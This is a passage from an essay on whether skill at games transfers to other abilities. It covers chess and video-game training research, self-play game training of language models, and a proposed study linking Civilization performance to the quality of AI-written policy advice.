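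Other studies test whether playing a game improves people's abilities. In one of their meta-analyses, *Do the Benefits of Chess Instruction Transfer to Academic and Cognitive Skills?* (2016), the psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined 24 studies of chess lessons for young people. Pupils who had lessons did better than those who didn't by about a third of a standard deviation, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd.

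However, none of the 24 studies had an ideal design, which would randomly assign some pupils to chess, some to another new activity and some to neither. Without the second group, it's hard to tell whether chess helped or the children responded to the novelty and attention. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), Sala and Gobet found that the benefits of chess, music and memory training shrank towards zero in better-designed studies. "Far transfer" means carrying a skill over to a very different task.

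Sala, Tatlidil and Gobet (2018) also found, in *Video Game Training Does Not Enhance Cognitive Ability*, that training people on video games had little or no effect on their cognitive abilities. People's skill at video games correlated only weakly with their cognitive ability. These results are averages across many kinds of game, so they don't rule out a stronger relationship for Civilization, but they make it risky to assume that any difficult game is a good test of intelligence.

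The chess research shows that practice at a game does little for people's other abilities, but this finding is easy to misapply to AI. CivBench-V and CivBench-VI test models without training them, and their results could reveal an ability that a model already has. Whether practice improves other abilities matters more for developers who train models on games in the hope of making them better at other work.

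### Training models on games

Training on games seems to improve language models at some other tasks. *SPIRAL* (2025) describes training on noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. As the follow-up *Stratagem* (2026) explains, two copies of a model play each other, and each gets a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The training makes the model more likely to reason in the ways that led to wins. Because the opponent is a copy, it improves at the same rate and the games stay challenging.

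This training raised scores by up to 10.5% on reasoning benchmarks, most of them in mathematics, although it contained no mathematics problems. It also worked better than training the model to imitate expert play. The researchers compared the same models before and after training, so the gain can't simply reflect differences between strong and weak models, as a correlation across models can.

The researchers also looked at which habits of reasoning carried over from the games to mathematics. Working through a problem case by case was about as common in the mathematics solutions (71%) as in the games (72%), but calculating expected values was much less common (28%, compared with 78% in the games). Mathematics problems may give less reason to calculate expected values. Policy advice often involves weighing uncertain gains and losses, so the habit might carry over better to a question about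 sanctions, but these benchmarks can't show that.

Solving a mathematics problem is very different from advising a minister, because the problem has a clear answer and nobody has to be persuaded to act on it. The games in the experiments were also tiny compared with Civilization. Still, the experiments show that far transfer is possible for models, so the poor results for chess lessons are a weak reason to dismiss it.

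### A study that could answer the question

A convincing study would need many models. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 15 models for an 80% chance of detecting a true partial correlation of 0.7 between game scores and advice quality, about 30 if the correlation is 0.5, and about 86 if it is 0.3. Models from one company often share data and training methods, so 30 models from six companies provide less evidence than 30 unrelated ones. Researchers should check that the result still holds when they leave out each company in turn.

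Each model would play several games, such as Civilization, full-press Diplomacy and a grand-strategy game. New games like those in *GENSTRAT* would make memorized strategy guides less useful. All the models would get the same software and starting positions. The researchers should use estimates of each player's chance of winning, as Chen and colleagues did, instead of in-game scores, which Liu and colleagues found can be misleading.

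To test the advice, the study could extend the blind comparison between models and experienced officials suggested earlier, using perhaps 20 current problems from government departments. Another official would act as the client and start with a vague request. The model could ask questions before writing a short memo with its recommendation, the alternatives and the probability of the main consequences. The client would leave some facts out of the request, such as a promise to an ally, that a good adviser would discover.

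The researchers would randomly assign advisers to clients and rotate them, as Weidmann and colleagues did with managers and teams. Otherwise, a model might look good only because its client explained things clearly.

Someone would first put all the memos into the same format, because experts might recognise a model's style. Three experts would then rate each memo. With 30 models and 20 problems, this comes to 1,800 ratings, or 900 hours at half an hour each. A second group of officials, who had not met the adviser, could try to turn each memo into a plan of action. If they misunderstood the memo, its advice was poor in a way that experts rating its reasoning might miss.

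Researchers could check the experts' judgments against events by scoring the memos' forecasts for the policy the government chose. They could also add a larger set of questions like those in *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), so that one surprise didn't decide the result. These questions would have to be about the future, but *Evaluating strategic reasoning in forecasting agents* points out that forecasts of live events aren't reproducible because the information online keeps changing, so the researchers would need to save everything each model read.

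The measure of general ability should combine many tests, to keep random error low, and leave out games and forecasting. Otherwise, it would already include part of what the researchers want to measure. They could then fit an equation to the results:

quality of advice = a + b × general ability + c × game score

If c is close to zero, game scores add little or nothing to what the general tests predict. If it is clearly positive, the researchers should use the equation to predict how well newly released models will advise, before anyone rates their memos. This would help show whether the relationship is real, because one found by trying many games and reporting only the best would probably not hold for new models.

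The games would be among the easier parts to pay for. Twenty games of Civilization VI for each of 30 models would cost between about $19,000 and $137,000 at CivBench-VI's prices. Finding enough officials with time to take part and real problems to contribute would be harder, and some of the problems would be secret.

The study could also test narrower predictions, such as whether a model that rarely checks on its rivals in Civilization also tends to overlook a second threat when it writes memos. In one game, the model playing Portugal overlooked France's diplomatic victory. Researchers could put two threats in each briefing file, make one much more prominent, and count how often each model mentions both. If the models that checked less often in the game also missed more threats in the files, even among models of similar general ability, the game logs would help a government decide which memos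 needed a second reader.
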